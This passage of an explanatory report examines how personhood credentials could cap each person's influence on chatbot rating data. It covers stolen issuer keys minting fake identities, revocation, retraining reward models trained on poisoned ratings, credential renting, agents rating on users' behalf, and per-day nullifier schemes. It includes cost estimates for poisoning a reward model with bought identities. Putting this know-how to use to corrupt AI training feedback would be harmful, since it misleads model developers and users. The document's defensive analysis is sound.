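Renting or stealing credentials gives an attacker one quota for each person involved, but an issuer that certifies people who don't exist can provide any number of identities. A clerk might take bribes to approve invented applicants, a careless issuer might accept edited pictures of passports, or a hacker might copy the issuer's signing key and create credentials that don't appear in its records. The signatures would be valid in all these cases, so checking them wouldn't expose the fakes.

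Porcelli's limit on the identities one person can have holds only if every accepted issuer is honest. Suppose a chatbot company accepts 20 issuers, each of which has certified 10,000 people, and a hacker steals one issuer's key and creates 50,000 more credentials. The company now has 250,000 apparent contributors, a fifth of them fake, however careful the other 19 issuers were. The hacker can also use the stolen key against the datasets of every other company that accepts that issuer.

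A company could catch some of this misuse by comparing counts. Issuers can publish how many people they have enrolled without naming anyone, and a university with 8,000 students shouldn't have certified 30,000. A stolen key wouldn't change the university's count, but if a company received more tokens than the university reported signing, it would know that someone else was using the key. A patient attacker could avoid detection by keeping the total below the number signed, since many honest people never use all their tokens.

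The company could also limit each issuer's total weight, as it does each person's. In the example, giving the hacked issuer's 60,000 credentials the same combined weight as another issuer's 10,000 would cut the fakes' share from 20% to about 4%. But the issuer's honest users would lose five-sixths of their influence, and a fixed limit would also penalise large issuers that had done nothing wrong.

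### What revocation can repair

Once someone discovers the fraud, removing the issuer's key cancels its outstanding tokens in Porcelli's system, so honest holders have to wait for a new key or enrol elsewhere.

Ratings already in the dataset stay there until the company deletes them. If the company recorded which issuer vouched for each rating, it can delete all the ratings from the affected issuer, but it can't separate the 50,000 fake contributors from the 10,000 real ones. Deleting them all would remove 5% of its honest contributors, who might all come from one country. If the issuer knew when the hacker copied the key, the company could keep the ratings it received before then.

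The company also has to retrain any model that learned from the fake ratings. A reward model trained on them scores a chatbot's answers, so both need retraining. If the chatbot then wrote training examples for a smaller model, that model may also be affected. Signed manifests like those of Stokes and colleagues, which link each model to its training data, would help the company find all the affected models. The company still couldn't recall copies that other people had downloaded.

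### When an AI agent uses the credential

Maria's credential shows that she enrolled, but it doesn't show whether she or her AI agent submitted a rating. Porcelli deliberately lets people delegate, and a website in his system can't distinguish a page Maria opened from one her software fetched. Delegation makes sense for reading, since an agent that looks up train times for her uses only her own quota. But a company that asks for ratings usually wants to know what Maria thinks.

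A person who lets an assistant submit her ratings gets no more than her own share of influence, but an assistant that rates for many people can hold all of their shares. If 30,000 of a company's 100,000 raters delegate to the same assistant, its maker could change all their ratings with one update, without anyone selling or stealing a credential.

Companies can enforce rules against delegation more easily when they employ the raters. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors hired to review ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI tools, after their agencies audited their work. A company can't dismiss anonymous volunteers, and if the volunteers use tokens, it can't compare ratings from the same person.

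Agents could instead identify themselves. Web Bot Auth, a standard under development, lets software sign its requests so that a website knows who operates it. A company could then set aside ratings from declared agents. This would work only for agents whose operators want to declare them. On RentAHuman, 300 of the 303 offers listed the poster as human, including all 99 that came through the channels for software.

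World has announced a feature called "human continuity". Value the Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents* describes it as a check that the same person is present across several sessions or actions. It might show that Maria was at her phone when her agent sent a rating, but not that she had read the answer.

### Making renting risky

Because a company can't recognise a rented credential, most proposed deterrents try to make renting a bad bargain for the buyer or the seller.

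One way to discourage people from selling their credentials is to let the buyer steal from the seller. Suppose the key that signs Maria's ratings also controls a deposit of $200. If she gives the key to a buyer, the buyer can take the deposit and close the account. Designers have proposed this for online voting. Idena's locked savings posed the opposite risk, that the seller would steal from the buyer. Such threats can work. One Idena operator complained that someone had stolen his balance, but the transactions suggested that a participant had obtained the key to their own account and emptied it.

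But these cases were rare, and the threat doesn't work if the operator sets up the account and pays the deposit, because the participant then has nothing to lose. A large deposit would also exclude poor people. Maria could avoid the risk by keeping her key and signing whatever the buyer asked. If the buyer didn't trust her, she could lock the key inside sealed hardware that signs only what the buyer approved.

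Researchers have designed "proofs of complete knowledge" to rule out that last arrangement. Such a proof shows that somebody can use the key without restriction, so Maria couldn't make a binding promise to sign only what the buyer wants. Ohlhaver and colleagues object that the proof doesn't show that this person is Maria. An operator who holds 1,400 people's keys could produce all 1,400 proofs.

Another type of token stays anonymous until someone exceeds the limit. Suppose Maria may submit one rating a day and her credential contains a secret number, 17. Each day her phone computes a second number that nobody else can predict, say 5. With her rating, it sends one point on the line

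y = 17 + 5x

where x comes from a hash of the rating. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the point is on the right line. If x is 2, then y is 27. The company can't work out the secret from this, because many different lines pass through one point.

If Maria or a buyer submits another rating that day, the phone must reveal a second point on the same line. Suppose x is now 4 and y is 37. Between the two points, y rises by 10 and x by 2, so the slope is 5 and the secret is 27 − 5 × 2 = 17. The next day's line has a different slope, so someone who rates once a day never reveals the secret. Real systems do the same arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime.

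The company can use a daily nullifier to see which points belong together. A company that checks nullifiers immediately can refuse the second rating, so this penalty is most useful when several websites share a limit and compare their records later. Once the websites have the secret, they can block the credential and perhaps link its earlier uses. They learn Maria's name only if the issuer recorded it, which Adler and colleagues advise against.

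This stops Maria from selling the same allowance to several buyers, or selling it and still using it herself. It doesn't stop a single buyer who stays within the limit. It could also expose innocent people, because a thief might overuse a stolen credential, or a phone restored from a backup might send a second point by mistake.

Repeated biometric checks force the buyer to keep going back to the seller. World's app could use its face check for this, though the company acknowledges in its white paper that the phone may not be running the right software or showing a real camera image. Even if the check is genuine, the seller can pass it and then hand control back to the buyer. Idena's participants did much the same every few weeks for pay.

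More frequent checks would raise the price. If a check takes five minutes and the seller earns Russia's median wage of $2.18 an hour, one round for 2,060 people costs about $374. Daily checks for a month would cost about $11,200, but every honest user would also spend two and a half hours in front of the camera. Users may also object to being tracked. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October about how Outlier tracks and identifies its workers. Scale AI rejected the allegations, and regulators haven't ruled on the complaints.

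The simplest deterrent is a smaller quota. At $13 per identity, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned ratings pays $13 if each person may submit 250, $325 if the limit is ten and $3,250 if it is one. A small quota also makes selling less attractive, because someone with a single token can't sell it and still take part, whereas someone with 1,000 tokens a month can sell most of them and hardly notice. Porcelli therefore considers one identity per site the ideal.

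Such a strict limit would leave a company with far fewer ratings from the honest users who rate most often. It also deters only people who want to use their credential themselves. Few chatbot users ever rate an answer, so most could sell their one rating without missing it.
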